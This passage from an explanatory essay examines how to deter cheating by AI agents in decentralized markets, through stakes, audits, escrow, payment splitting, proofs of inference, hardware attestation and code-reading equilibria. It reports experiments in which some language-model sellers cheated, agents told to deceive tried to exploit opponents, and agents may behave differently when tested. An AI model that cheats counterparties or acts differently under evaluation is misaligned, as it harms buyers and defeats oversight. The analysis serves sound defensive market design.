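All these figures assume that cheating always costs the agent its stake and its reputation. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies what happens when checks are unreliable. The setting is networks in which independent operators supply services such as storage or computing, and an audit each period gives a pass or a fail. The penalty for failing consists of the lost stake plus the value of the future income lost through a worse standing. To keep an operator honest, the penalty must be at least

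gain from cheating / increase in the chance of failing.

Suppose cheating saves an operator $20. Honest operators fail 5% of audits by mistake, and cheats fail 45%. Cheating raises the chance of failure by 40 percentage points, so the penalty for failing must be at least $20 / 0.4 = $50 to deter it. If the network carries out only half of the audits, chosen at random, the minimum penalty rises to $100. If cheats are no more likely to fail than honest operators, no penalty for failing deters cheating.

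This is a particular problem for AI services. An auditor who samples a model's answers may be unable to tell whether they came from the expensive model the customer paid for or a cheap substitute. As the substitutes get better, the required penalty grows without limit. Large penalties also hurt honest operators who fail by mistake, so these operators must earn enough to cover those losses. Qazi concludes that such networks should improve verification first.

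An operator that fails an audit goes on probation at lower pay, so it might prefer to start again under a new identity. To deter this, Qazi also requires that the cost of the new identity, the forfeited stake and the income lost while the old deposit stays locked together outweigh the benefit of escaping probation. The model assumes that each piece of hardware can have only one identity, for example because the manufacturer built a key into it. An agent that is only software has no equivalent limit.

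*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, calculates how large a stake must be when it is the only deterrent to cheating. It divides the value at risk by the chance of detection and by the share of the stake that a caught cheat forfeits. For a high-risk task worth $100,000, an agent would have to lock up about $376,000. The agent gets the money back after honest work, usually within hours or days. Another version of the calculation requires $324,000 and puts the cost of locking it up at about $89 a day. That is cheap for a $100,000 task, so a small developer would struggle more to raise the $324,000. *AgentCity* suggests that small agents could pool their stakes. But pooling would also spread the penalty, so each member would have less to lose by cheating.

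### What else the model leaves out

Gatta and colleagues leave strategic reviewers, differences between customers, and random variation in feedback for future research. They also model one name at a time and let a cheat take money for only one period before the consequences arrive. Most of these simplifications probably understate the profit from cheating.

The delay before complaints reach other customers could matter most. If it lasted three months, the freight agent could take $700 three times. That would be worth about $1,900 today, compared with $600 for staying honest. Neither a $50 re-entry cost nor an 8% stake would come close to preventing this cheating.

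An owner with several names loses less when it abandons one of them. Customers who leave the dishonest freight agent may move to another agent with the same owner, so the owner keeps part of the business that the model counts as lost. The owner can also build up a spare name in advance, which fake reviews would speed up, so that it doesn't have to start again at $10 a month.

However, the model leaves out conscience and the law, and it assumes that owners calculate perfectly. Language models do not seem to behave like the sellers in these models. In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, most sales were honest even when cheating paid better. The deposit was $8 and a counterfeit sale brought an extra profit of $2, so cheating stopped paying once buyers challenged more than a quarter of the counterfeits, but some sellers still cheated.

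*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* likewise found that GPT-5.1 agents did not follow the strategies predicted by standard theory. Giving the agents some concern for others made them less dishonest, but this is only partly reassuring because the owner writes the agent's instructions and can remove that concern. An owner who calculates the payoff can also let an honest agent trade as usual until its volume peaks, then keep the payments and shut it down.

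## Holding payment back: escrow and instalments

The freight agent could steal $700 because its customers had paid in advance. That sum was their exposure, the most a party can lose to a counterparty at a given moment. Reducing exposure makes cheating less attractive, and even a modest cut can be enough. In the worked example, the best-known agent would earn more by staying honest if it could steal at most $644 instead of $700. Buyers can reduce their exposure by releasing payment to the seller only when the work arrives, or by paying for small pieces of work one at a time.

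### The steps of an escrow

ERC-8183, by Crapis and colleagues, specifies each step of the escrow. Suppose the importer's agent uses it for the $20 translation job.

1. The client creates the job and names an evaluator and a deadline. The client and provider agree on the price.
2. The client sends $20 to a program on the blockchain. It can't take the money back on its own after this, so the provider can safely start work.
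3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator approves the work, and the program pays the provider, or the evaluator rejects it, and the program refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

ERC-8183 has no step for disputes, and the evaluator's decision is final. The client can release the money only if it is also the evaluator. In many other escrows, the buyer can release the money and a third party gets involved only if the buyer complains, which is faster and cheaper when most sales go well. One participant in the public discussion of Crapis and colleagues' draft asked why the client could not release the money itself.

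The timeout determines who loses out when nobody responds, and under ERC-8183 it is the provider. If the translations arrive on time but the evaluator has crashed, the client can end up with both the file and the $20. Paying the provider by default would instead harm a client whose evaluator had crashed before it could reject a bad file. The sample code published with the draft can pay the evaluator a fee for approving work, which gives it some reason to respond. But the code pays nothing for a rejection, so the evaluator also has a reason to approve doubtful work.

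Escrow alone does not punish a seller for trying to cheat. *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour* (Andrei and Veltri, 2025) models a sale with escrow as a trust game in which a seller who cheats ends up worse off than if there had been no sale. That is plausible for someone who has to post a parcel, but an agent can produce a file of nonsense for perhaps a cent. At $20 a job, submitting nonsense is profitable if more than one evaluator in 2,000 approves it, and the seller can change its name whenever its record gets too bad. If each rejection also cost the seller a $1 deposit, submitting nonsense would be profitable only if more than about one evaluator in 20 approved it.

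### Who can steal and who can stall

Escrow moves the temptation from the seller to whoever controls the money.

| Form of escrow | Who can take the money | How it can get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| A market operator holds it | The operator | The operator stops responding |
| Two of three signatures release it | Any two of the buyer, seller and arbiter | The buyer and seller disagree and the arbiter has disappeared |
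| A program holds it and a named evaluator decides | The provider or the client, with the evaluator's help | The evaluator delays until the deadline |
| Both sides leave deposits and there is no arbiter | The seller, if the buyer confirms without getting the work | The buyer never confirms |

Darknet markets mostly used an escrow service, which could belong to the market or be independent, according to *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces*.

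With two-of-three signatures, the buyer sends the $20 to an address linked to three keys. The buyer, the seller and an arbiter hold one each, and any two of the keys can move the money. If the sale goes well, the buyer and seller sign without the arbiter. If they disagree, the arbiter signs with whichever side it thinks is right. The arbiter can't take the money alone, and if it disappears, the other two can still settle. But they then have to agree, so a seller who has sent nothing could demand to keep $5 before signing a refund of the other $15.

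This arrangement works only if three different parties each hold one key. If the arbiter is the seller under another name, the seller holds two keys and can take the $20 as soon as it arrives.

A program like the one in ERC-8183 follows public rules and does not profit from theft, but somebody may be able to change those rules. The draft's sample code lets an administrator replace the program, or raise the fees on approved jobs to as much as 100% of the payment. A market that used this code unchanged would still have an operator who could take the money.

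### Deposits from both sides

Two-sided deposits need no arbiter. Suppose the translations are worth $30 to the importer and cost the seller $8 to produce. The importer's agent locks up the $20 price plus a $20 deposit, and the seller locks up a $20 deposit. If the importer's agent confirms delivery by the deadline, the program returns both deposits and pays the seller. Otherwise, the program burns all $60 by sending it to an address that nobody controls.

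| What happens | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers, buyer confirms | $10 | $12 |
| Seller delivers, buyer lets the money burn | −$10 | −$28 |
| Seller sends nothing, buyer confirms anyway | −$20 | $20 |
| Seller sends nothing, buyer lets the money burn | −$40 | −$20 |

A buyer does $20 better by confirming, whether or not the translations have arrived, because confirming recovers the deposit. A purely selfish buyer therefore always confirms, so even with deposits the two are back in the original trust game. A seller who knows the buyer will confirm sends nothing and makes $20 instead of $12.

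The scheme works only if the seller believes that a cheated buyer might let the money burn. People sometimes carry out threats like this out of anger. An agent's owner could also program it never to confirm without delivery, but the seller can't see the program, and the owner might override it to save $20. A long record of burning would make the buyer's threat more convincing, but a buyer with a new name doesn't have one.

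The threat can deter cheating even if it isn't certain to be carried out, though. Suppose the seller thinks a cheated buyer will give in with probability *q*. Sending nothing then earns the seller 20*q* − 20(1 − *q*) dollars on average, which exceeds the $12 from honest work only if *q* is above 80%. A fraudster who can't translate at all gives up no honest earnings by cheating, but still profits only if more than half of buyers give in. Without the seller's deposit, a fraudster would profit if any buyers gave in.

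The right size for the buyer's deposit is harder to choose. With a deposit of $1, a cheated buyer would lose only $1 more by refusing to confirm, so the threat to refuse would be believable. But a buyer who had received good translations could also let the money burn and lose only $1, so it could demand that the seller send back $10 before it confirmed. The seller, with $40 at stake, would probably pay. A larger deposit makes this extortion less believable, but also makes it more expensive for a cheated buyer to refuse to confirm.

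Since nobody judges the work, neither side can plant a judge under another name. An agent with a new name can lose its deposit just as one with an old name can. But the importer has to lock up $40 to buy something for $20, and if its agent crashes before confirming, both sides lose everything they put in. Two-sided deposits therefore seem best for jobs that finish quickly and where both sides can easily tell whether the work has arrived.

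### Escrow on AlphaBay

There is much more evidence about escrow run by a market operator. AlphaBay, a darknet market, operated from December 2014 until the police closed it in July 2017. For each listing, its vendors chose whether to use escrow or require the buyer to finalize early, which meant releasing payment before the goods arrived. Buyers couldn't change the terms, but they could choose another listing, sometimes from the same vendor.

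*Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs* (Andrei, Barrera and colleagues, 2023) analysed 466,714 sales of eight types of drugs on AlphaBay between March 2015 and January 2017. Vendors offered escrow on 80% of the 30,459 listings. Andrei and Veltri used data collected from the site in January 2017, which also covered other goods. Of 1,147,768 sales with reviews, 60% went through escrow and 40% used early release.

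Vendors had good reasons to want their money early. While the market held a payment, the price of bitcoin could fall, the police could seize the money, or the operators could steal it. A buyer could also refuse to release the money even when the parcel was good. Andrei and colleagues expected established vendors to avoid these risks by asking for the money early, since their regular customers already trusted them.

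They found some support for this, but the effects were small. The probability that a vendor used escrow was one percentage point lower with an extra 305 sales to returning customers, and lower by a similar amount with an extra 100 days on the market. The number of good reviews made no clear difference.

Andrei and colleagues also found that escrow listings made 5.4 fewer sales than early-release listings, after adjusting for the vendor, month, drug, quantity and other factors. The average listing made about 15 sales. Higher prices did not seem to explain the difference. They suggest that escrow crowds out trust between traders, because buyers who paid early left warmer reviews and mentioned trust more often. But vendors may also have demanded early payment for the products they expected to sell best, which would produce the same pattern. Escrow was associated with higher sales only for purchases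 worth more than $1,098.

Escrow was associated with less fraud. Andrei and Veltri counted reviews containing words such as "scammer" and estimated that escrow sales had about 21% fewer of them. They adjusted for the vendor's ratings and time on the market, but vendors who can demand early payment may be more reliable in other ways. Some buyers who paid early may also have written their reviews before the parcel was due. Both would make escrow look less effective than it was.

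When a buyer did not confirm delivery, AlphaBay's staff decided who got the money. They could not inspect the parcel, and buyers had no way to hold them accountable. These two studies are based on listings and reviews, which do not show how often the staff decided correctly.

The most worrying part for an agent market is that buyers gave up escrow for sellers they trusted. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a better reputation can increase the temptation to steal. A market could let established sellers receive small payments early but require escrow above a fixed amount, regardless of the seller's record.

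### When the evaluator is the other side

An agent market could have an independent evaluator, rather than its own staff, settle disputes. A program can check that the evaluator and the provider have different addresses, but it can't check that they are different people.

Participants in the discussion of Crapis and colleagues' draft described how a seller could exploit this by getting the client to name an evaluator that the seller secretly controls. The seller then submits a worthless file, the evaluator approves it, and the program releases the $20. On the blockchain this looks like a normal completed job, which the draft recommends recording in the seller's favor.

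The client can cheat in a similar way. ERC-8183 allows a client to be its own evaluator, so a client can receive good translations, reject them and get its money back. A provider can refuse jobs in which the client's own address is the evaluator, but the client can easily use a second address as the evaluator.

One developer in the discussion proposed drawing the evaluator at random from a pool. To join, an evaluator has to deposit a stake and wait about 24 hours. Each evaluator's chance of being chosen is proportional to its stake, so a cheat gains nothing by splitting one stake among a hundred names. If every name had the same chance, a cheat with 1,000 names in a pool with 100 honest evaluators would be chosen 91% of the time.

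A seller can still buy influence, because with 10% of the total stake it will evaluate its own work in one job out of ten. The version that the developer was testing drew the evaluator when the client funded the job, before the seller submitted anything. A seller could therefore do honest work when a stranger was chosen and submit junk when one of its own names was chosen. Drawing the evaluator after the submission would prevent this.

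A jury makes it harder for a cheat to control the decision. If five jurors are drawn independently, in proportion to stake, and the majority wins, a seller with 10% of the stake controls the majority less than 1% of the time, but a seller with 40% controls it about 32% of the time. Each juror also needs a reason not to take bribes, so the stake they could lose must be worth more than the gain from a corrupt decision. Someone then has to decide which decisions were corrupt, and that person could also be the seller under another name.

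### Payments too small to judge

Most agent payments are too small to pay for an evaluator. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 66 million x402 payments made between March and August 2026, and the median was one cent. They point out that evaluator fees and minimum payments, which can be $1, are far larger.

Checking only a sample of the payments doesn't help much. If a check costs $1 and each payment is one cent, checking one payment in 100 costs as much, on average, as the payments themselves. Checking one in 2,000 would cost only 5% of the payments' value, but by Qazi's formula, the penalty for getting caught would then have to be at least $20 to deter a seller from stealing one cent.

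A buyer that expects to make 10,000 one-cent purchases from the same service could put $100 in a single escrow and pay $1 for one decision about all of them. For a few purchases, it makes more sense to risk one cent at a time and stop buying if the seller cheats.

### Splitting the job

The importer could do the same with the translations by dividing the 400 product descriptions into 20 batches and paying $1 before each one. If a batch doesn't arrive, the importer stops paying, so it can't lose more than $1. Each batch costs the seller 40 cents to produce. A seller that sends nothing saves that 40 cents but gives up 60 cents of profit on every remaining batch, or $6 if ten remain.

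The last batch raises the same problem as the last round of the trust game. A selfish seller would keep the final dollar without delivering, and a buyer who expects this may refuse to start. Paying after delivery shifts the risk to the seller, since the buyer can keep the last batch without paying.

One solution is not to announce which batch is the last. This also worked in the donor game with language models. The prospect of another job has a similar effect. The buyer could also put just the last payment in escrow, or make it so small that losing it hardly matters.

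The first payment should be small too, because a fraudster who can't translate at all will take it and leave. The importer could therefore pay the $20 in ten instalments:

25¢, 50¢, $1.25, $3, $5, $5, $3, $1.25, 50¢, 25¢

The payments grow as the buyer gains experience with the seller and shrink as the job nears its end. If production costs are 40% of the price throughout, a selfish seller who expects the buyer to keep paying will deliver everything except the last batch. After receiving the second $5, for example, the seller could save $2 by sending nothing, but it would give up $3.10. That is the profit on the next three batches plus the final 25 cents, which it plans to take without delivering the last batch. The buyer should expect to lose that 25 cents, but the whole job is worth $10 more to the buyer than it costs.

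This growth in trust depends only on the buyer's own experience, so a seller can't speed it up with fake reviews. But a seller can still cheat many buyers out of their first payment. One that took 25 cents from each of 10,000 buyers, changing names as needed, would collect $2,500. The fraud is profitable if finding each new victim, including the cost of any new names, costs less than 25 cents.

Agents can use much smaller instalments than people can, because they can easily make hundreds of payments. Ling and colleagues counted network fees of about a quarter of a cent per payment. Paying for the 400 descriptions one by one would therefore add about $1 in fees, compared with 5 cents for 20 batches.

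Not every job can be split, however, because half of a computer program may be useless. Even when a job can be split, the buyer may not find a mistake in an early batch until after paying for everything. ERC-8183 treats each job as a single delivery. One participant in the discussion asked for linked jobs for work done in stages, such as running an investment strategy. For now, a client can create a separate job for each stage, but may then have to pay an evaluator fee for each one.

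### Getting what you paid for with x402

x402 is well suited to small instalments because every request carries its own payment. But even one of these payments can go wrong. A web server can answer a request within milliseconds, while a blockchain payment takes longer and may still fail. If the seller answers first, it may never get paid. If the payment goes through first, the buyer may get nothing.

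Li, Wang and Wang (2026) showed in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* that, in practice, buyers can receive more than they paid for and sellers can take payment without delivering. They sent more than 25,000 payment requests through test systems and examined live services. In one live test, a single payment produced 248 deliveries. In other tests, the payment went through but the server refused to provide the service.

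Some of the repairs are ordinary good practice. A server should record each payment before it delivers anything, so that nobody can use the payment twice. It should also wait until the blockchain is unlikely to reverse the payment. Li and colleagues recommend waiting at least three blocks (about six seconds) on Base for purchases under $1 and at least 12 for purchases above $10. These measures protect sellers and prevent accidents, but they don't stop a dishonest seller from keeping the money and sending nothing.

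*Agentic Settlement Protocol* cites two other projects that add refunds. x402r backs refunds with escrow. The Commerce Payments Protocol authorises a payment first and collects it later, as a hotel does with a guest's card. Someone still has to decide when a buyer deserves a refund.

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that makes this decision unnecessary when the seller fails to deliver. The buyer first locks up enough money for a series of purchases from one seller. For each purchase, the seller does the work and sends the result in encrypted form. The payment is set up so that the seller can collect it only by revealing the key that decrypts the result. A go-between acting for the buyer checks this and approves the payment. The seller then reveals the key to get paid, or collects the money directly from the blockchain, which makes the key public.

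A402 requires sellers to run the work on trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it is running. This prevents a seller from encrypting a random file and charging for it. The go-between also uses trusted hardware, so it can't change the accounts. The system is fast because individual purchases normally don't use the blockchain. The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests per second, with a delay of about a third of a second.

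A402 protects a buyer from non-delivery even if the seller adopted its name a minute ago. But it assumes the hardware is secure, and it does not cover attacks that extract secrets from a chip indirectly, for example by timing its calculations. The hardware also proves only that the agreed program produced the file, so the importer's agent will still pay if that program translates Thai badly.

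## Checking the work or the program instead of the name

If the importer's agent could check for itself whether the translations are right, the seller's name and history would hardly matter. The checks range from tests of the output that take almost no computing to mathematical proofs that take dozens of times as much computing as the job itself.

### Testing the output

For some jobs, checking an answer is far easier than finding it. If the importer's agent hires a stranger to recover the password of a locked file, it can test the password in a second. A mathematical proof written for a checking program such as Lean is similar, because the program verifies every step. These checks work even if the seller created its key ten minutes ago, and a seller can't get a wrong answer past them by changing its name.

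Passing a test doesn't rule out problems that the test doesn't check for. Software can pass every test the buyer runs and still send the buyer's data to someone else. A seller that knows the tests in advance can also write software that handles only the tested cases.

Translations are harder to test. The importer's agent can check that the file has 400 descriptions in the right language and that the sizes and prices match the originals, but fluent nonsense would pass those checks. The agent could also plant some descriptions for which it already has good translations. If a seller botches a share *s* of the descriptions at random, the chance that it botches none of *k* planted ones is (1 − *s*)^*k*. With 20 planted descriptions, a seller that botches half the job escapes detection about once in a million attempts, but one that botches a tenth escapes 12% of the time. Cutting that to 1% takes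 44 planted descriptions. The importer also needs to plant different descriptions in each job, because a seller with several names could compare the jobs it receives and spot the repeats.

Buyers can also use test questions to guess which model is behind an agent, usually from the text it writes. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a hidden system prompt can change that text enough to make an honest seller seem dishonest. Its own test is based instead on how the agent uses tools.

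### Having others repeat the work

If no cheap test exists, the buyer can pay other agents to do the same job and compare the results. Hiring two more agents roughly triples the cost. If all three worked separately, an exact match is good evidence that they ran the same program on the same input.

Exact matches are difficult with language models because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next, and one changed word can alter everything after it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding. Other methods, such as *TOPLOC* and *DiFR* (2025), tolerate small differences. *TOPLOC* compares compact fingerprints of the numbers inside the model, and in its tests these revealed every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme,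 one version of *DiFR* could almost perfectly detect a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from only two output tokens, the word fragments in which models write.

The checker needs the model's weights, the full prompt and the random seed that the seller used. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model never has these.

When runs are exactly repeatable, one honest checker can be enough. If two runs disagree, a referee compares their states halfway through to learn which half contains the first difference, then keeps halving that stretch until a single step remains. A calculation with a million steps takes about 20 comparisons, and the referee recalculates only one step.

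But when new names are free, it is hard to be sure that even one checker is honest. A seller that controls all the checkers can run a cheap model once and submit the same answer under every name. Having checkers commit to their answers before seeing anyone else's stops them from copying strangers, but one owner can still use the same answer for all its own names.

Checkers with different owners can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose each of three checkers has a 5% chance of mistranslating a safety warning. If their mistakes are independent, at least two get it wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If all three run the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, so the buyer pays for three checks that are no more accurate than one. Different models are therefore better for catching errors, though running the same model is useful for catching a seller that did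 less work than promised.

### Random audits

Repeating every job is wasteful if most sellers are honest. A market can instead audit a random sample and take a deposit from anyone it catches. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of an audit and *D* the deposit. If a caught cheat loses both the gain and the deposit, cheating fails to pay when

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*g*.

Suppose a fraudster who can't translate takes the $20 job and submits nonsense, and the market holds the $20 until any audit is over. With a 10% chance of an audit, the fraudster has a 90% chance of collecting the $20, worth $18 on average. The deposit must be more than $180 for a 10% chance of losing it to outweigh that $18. If a caught fraudster could keep the payment, the deposit would have to be more than $200. A seller that can do the job honestly for $8 would give up a $12 profit by cheating, so a deposit of more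 than $60 would be enough to deter it.

Rarer audits save money but require larger deposits. The table is based on the assumptions that an audit costs $5 and that locking up the deposit for one day costs the seller 0.1% of the deposit.

| Chance of an audit | Deposit must exceed | Average audit cost per job | Cost of locking up the deposit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | $2.50 | 2¢ | $2.52 |
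| 10% | $180 | 50¢ | 18¢ | 68¢ |
| 5% | $380 | 25¢ | 38¢ | 63¢ |
| 1% | $1,980 | 5¢ | $1.98 | $2.03 |

On these assumptions, the cheapest policy is to audit about 6% of jobs, at a total cost of about 61 cents per job. If audits sometimes missed cheating, deposits would need to be larger, as in Qazi's model.

The deposit also has to grow with the number of jobs a seller takes on at once. Suppose a single $380 deposit covers 100 jobs, each with a 5% chance of an audit, and a fraudulent seller submits nonsense for all of them. The seller will almost certainly lose the deposit, but will collect about $1,900 from the roughly 95 jobs that aren't audited. The market could require a separate deposit for each job, or hold all 100 payments until the audits are over and cancel them all if any job fails its audit.

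A deposit doesn't deter a seller who can avoid it by changing names. If the market lets newcomers start without one, a caught fraudster loses only the $20 payment and the price of a new name. With a 10% chance of an audit and new names at $5, the fraudster makes an average of $18 − 50¢ = $17.50 per job. The market would have to audit more than 80% of jobs to make this unprofitable. The same problem arises if sellers can withdraw their deposits before an audit. To prevent both, the market can collect a deposit for each new name before giving the seller any work, and return it only once the time for an audit has passed.

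The buyer still has to trust the auditor, which could be the seller under another name, like an evaluator in ERC-8183.

### Proving which model ran

A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model) removes the need for a trusted auditor, because anyone can check it. The seller first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which binds the seller to those weights without listing them. With each answer, the seller provides a proof that the committed model produced that answer from that prompt. The proof system turns the calculation into a very long list of equations and tests random combinations of them, so even one false step would almost certainly be detected.

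Such proofs used to be far too slow for commercial use. *DiFR* cites a 2024 system, zkLLM, that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token.

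| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Computing time, compared with running the model | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.8 MB per request |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers by default | The whole reply | One token |

The overhead figure for FlashProve comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The difference in overhead is smaller than it looks, because Solberg compares Sable with a specially written program for running the model. Sable takes about 90 times as long as a standard fast program.

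On rented computers, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or 4.4 cents each in batches of four. If each product description and its translation take 200 tokens together, the importer's job comes to about 80,000 tokens, and proving all of it would cost roughly 88 cents, which is affordable on a $20 job. The median x402 payment is one cent, and even the smallest of these proofs would cost several times that.

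Sable also requires the seller to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because the approximate decimal arithmetic in ordinary models is hard to prove exactly. This version picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time. On two related models, the change lowered scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a customer could reconstruct the whole model, so Solberg recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public.

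A proof of inference doesn't show that the answer is good, since a model that runs as promised can still mistranslate a safety warning. The proof also doesn't cover facts that the model gets from outside tools. The buyer also needs to see the whole prompt, or at least a commitment to it, because otherwise the seller could add an instruction to do the job badly. But if the seller's main asset is a clever prompt, revealing it would let others copy the product. Song therefore proposes a system that commits to the prompt and keeps it hidden.

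Even so, these proofs could make names much less important. A buyer who knows a certain model translates Thai well could hire any seller that proves it is using that model with a suitable prompt. The buyer would rely on the model's record, which a seller couldn't escape or fake by changing names. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version is running would also let users know whether outside evaluations of a model still apply.

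Proving only a random part of the calculation can take much less time than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the seller commits to every intermediate number, and the buyer then asks to see a random few. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. As with an audit, the buyer may fail to catch a cheat.

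Song works out how many samples such a system needs. If a seller fakes half of the calculation, each sample has a 50% chance of missing the fraud, so the chance that 105 samples would all miss it is 1 in 2^105. The chance has to be this small because a seller can generate proofs in private until one passes, without risking a deposit. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, after which the chance of success is still below one in a trillion. The system uses 105 samples in each of three groups, 315 in all. Even then, a seller could fake just under half of the calculation every time and pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 2,073 samples in all. Proofs can also be slow, even with sampling. In one of Song's tests, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

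Buyers may want proof of an agent's other code and settings as well as its model. In a prototype by Zhang and colleagues, such proofs usually took 39 to 48 seconds to produce, and up to 190 seconds when they covered more data. Checking one took about 70 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues think proving every step of an agent's reasoning would take too much computation, so they would check the configuration when the agent starts, produce further evidence in batches, and require a stronger proof of a particular job only if there is a dispute.

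### Trusting the hardware

Hardware attestation, which the A402 payment protocol relies on, can also show which program is running, without enormous extra computation. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software it loads into a protected area, then signs the fingerprint with a key linked to the manufacturer. The buyer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.

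Large companies already use attestation. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after it passes attestation. But Google runs its own data centres, while in an open agent market the machine may belong to the anonymous seller, who can take it apart and try to extract its secrets.

Buyers therefore have to trust the manufacturer's keys, its software and the chip's resistance to attack, as Song points out. Only certain chips support attestation. A seller that extracted a signing key from one chip might be able to forge attestations for a thousand names until the manufacturer revoked the key. Attestation makes sense when this attack would cost more than the seller could steal, which is probably true of most one-cent purchases. Like a proof of inference, it doesn't guarantee that the program does the job well.

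ERC-8004's validation registry could eventually publish the results of all these checks. Xiong and colleagues list its intended uses as proofs of inference, hardware attestation and repeated execution backed by stakes, but they found no confirmed deployment of the registry on the main networks by May 2026.

### Programs that read each other's code

In theory, two strangers can cooperate in a single anonymous encounter if each can read the program that will make the other's decision. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces this idea to a 2004 paper by Tennenholtz on "program equilibrium".

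Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In an ordinary single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose that each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One such program is:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

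If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This is called a program equilibrium. It doesn't depend on reputation or future dealings, and a new name makes no difference because the program doesn't use names.

The rule is fragile, since a single extra space in one program would make both defect. A later program called FairBot avoids this by looking for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so a program that always defects can't exploit it.

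Two FairBots with enough time to search for proofs will cooperate rather than each wait for the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S were provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so S would be true. The theorem then implies that a proof of S exists.

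Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, and many pairs that divide the gains very unequally are too, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure without the other's help.

Language-model agents lack most of what this theory requires. Their decisions come from billions of weights, and nobody can reliably predict an agent's behavior by reading them. A buyer could run a copy of the seller's agent to see what it does, but the agent's output may vary randomly between runs, or it may behave differently during a test. The buyer would also need to know that the program it checked is the one that will act, because an owner can change an agent at any time. Proofs and attestation help with this, but they don't make the program understandable. Many agents also have instructions that they shouldn't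 reveal, such as the highest price they may pay.

Escrow programs on a blockchain avoid some of these problems, because both sides can read the rules before they commit money. But these programs control only the payment, and the seller's agent still decides how well to translate.

A language model can also write a short, readable program to make the decision for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can understand such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

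In a second experiment, agents run by the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The agents told to deceive when it helped them tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much better than them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agents would cooperate in a single encounter. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches the agents could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own, so the prospect of retaliation may have discouraged cheating.

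Reading sellers' programs could help a buyer considerably, even if the buyer sometimes misjudged them. In the trust game by Bolton and colleagues, an honest sale gains the buyer 15 and a dishonest one costs 35, so buying from a random stranger is profitable on average only if more than 70% of sellers are honest. Suppose the buyer could read each seller's program and judge it correctly 88% of the time, whether it was honest or not. Buying only from sellers that passed would then be profitable if more than about 24% of all sellers were honest. Current models may well be more accurate than o4-mini. But the strategies in that test came from a public research library, and a dishonest seller would write its program to fool the buyer.

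## Making a new name cost something

When a buyer can't check the work or the program, it must rely on the seller's record. A bad record deters cheating only if the seller loses something by replacing it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that when new names are free, a large market can still sustain cooperation quite well, but only if it treats newcomers badly.

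### A game in which anyone can start again

In each round of their model, players from a large group meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of newcomers join. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but players can take new names for free between rounds, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a newcomer.

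If names were permanent, a mild rule would be enough: cooperate with everyone except players who broke the rule in the last round. A player who cheated would gain 1 and then lose 2 in the next round. When new names are free, the cheat can return as a newcomer and avoid that loss.

Under a harsher rule, everyone cooperates until somebody cheats, and then everyone cheats forever. Players can't escape the punishment by changing names, because it falls on every name. But players make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key or losing their connection mid-game. If each player makes a mistake 1% of the time, a group of 1,000 makes about ten per round, so cooperation ends almost immediately. A single malicious player could also end it by cheating once.

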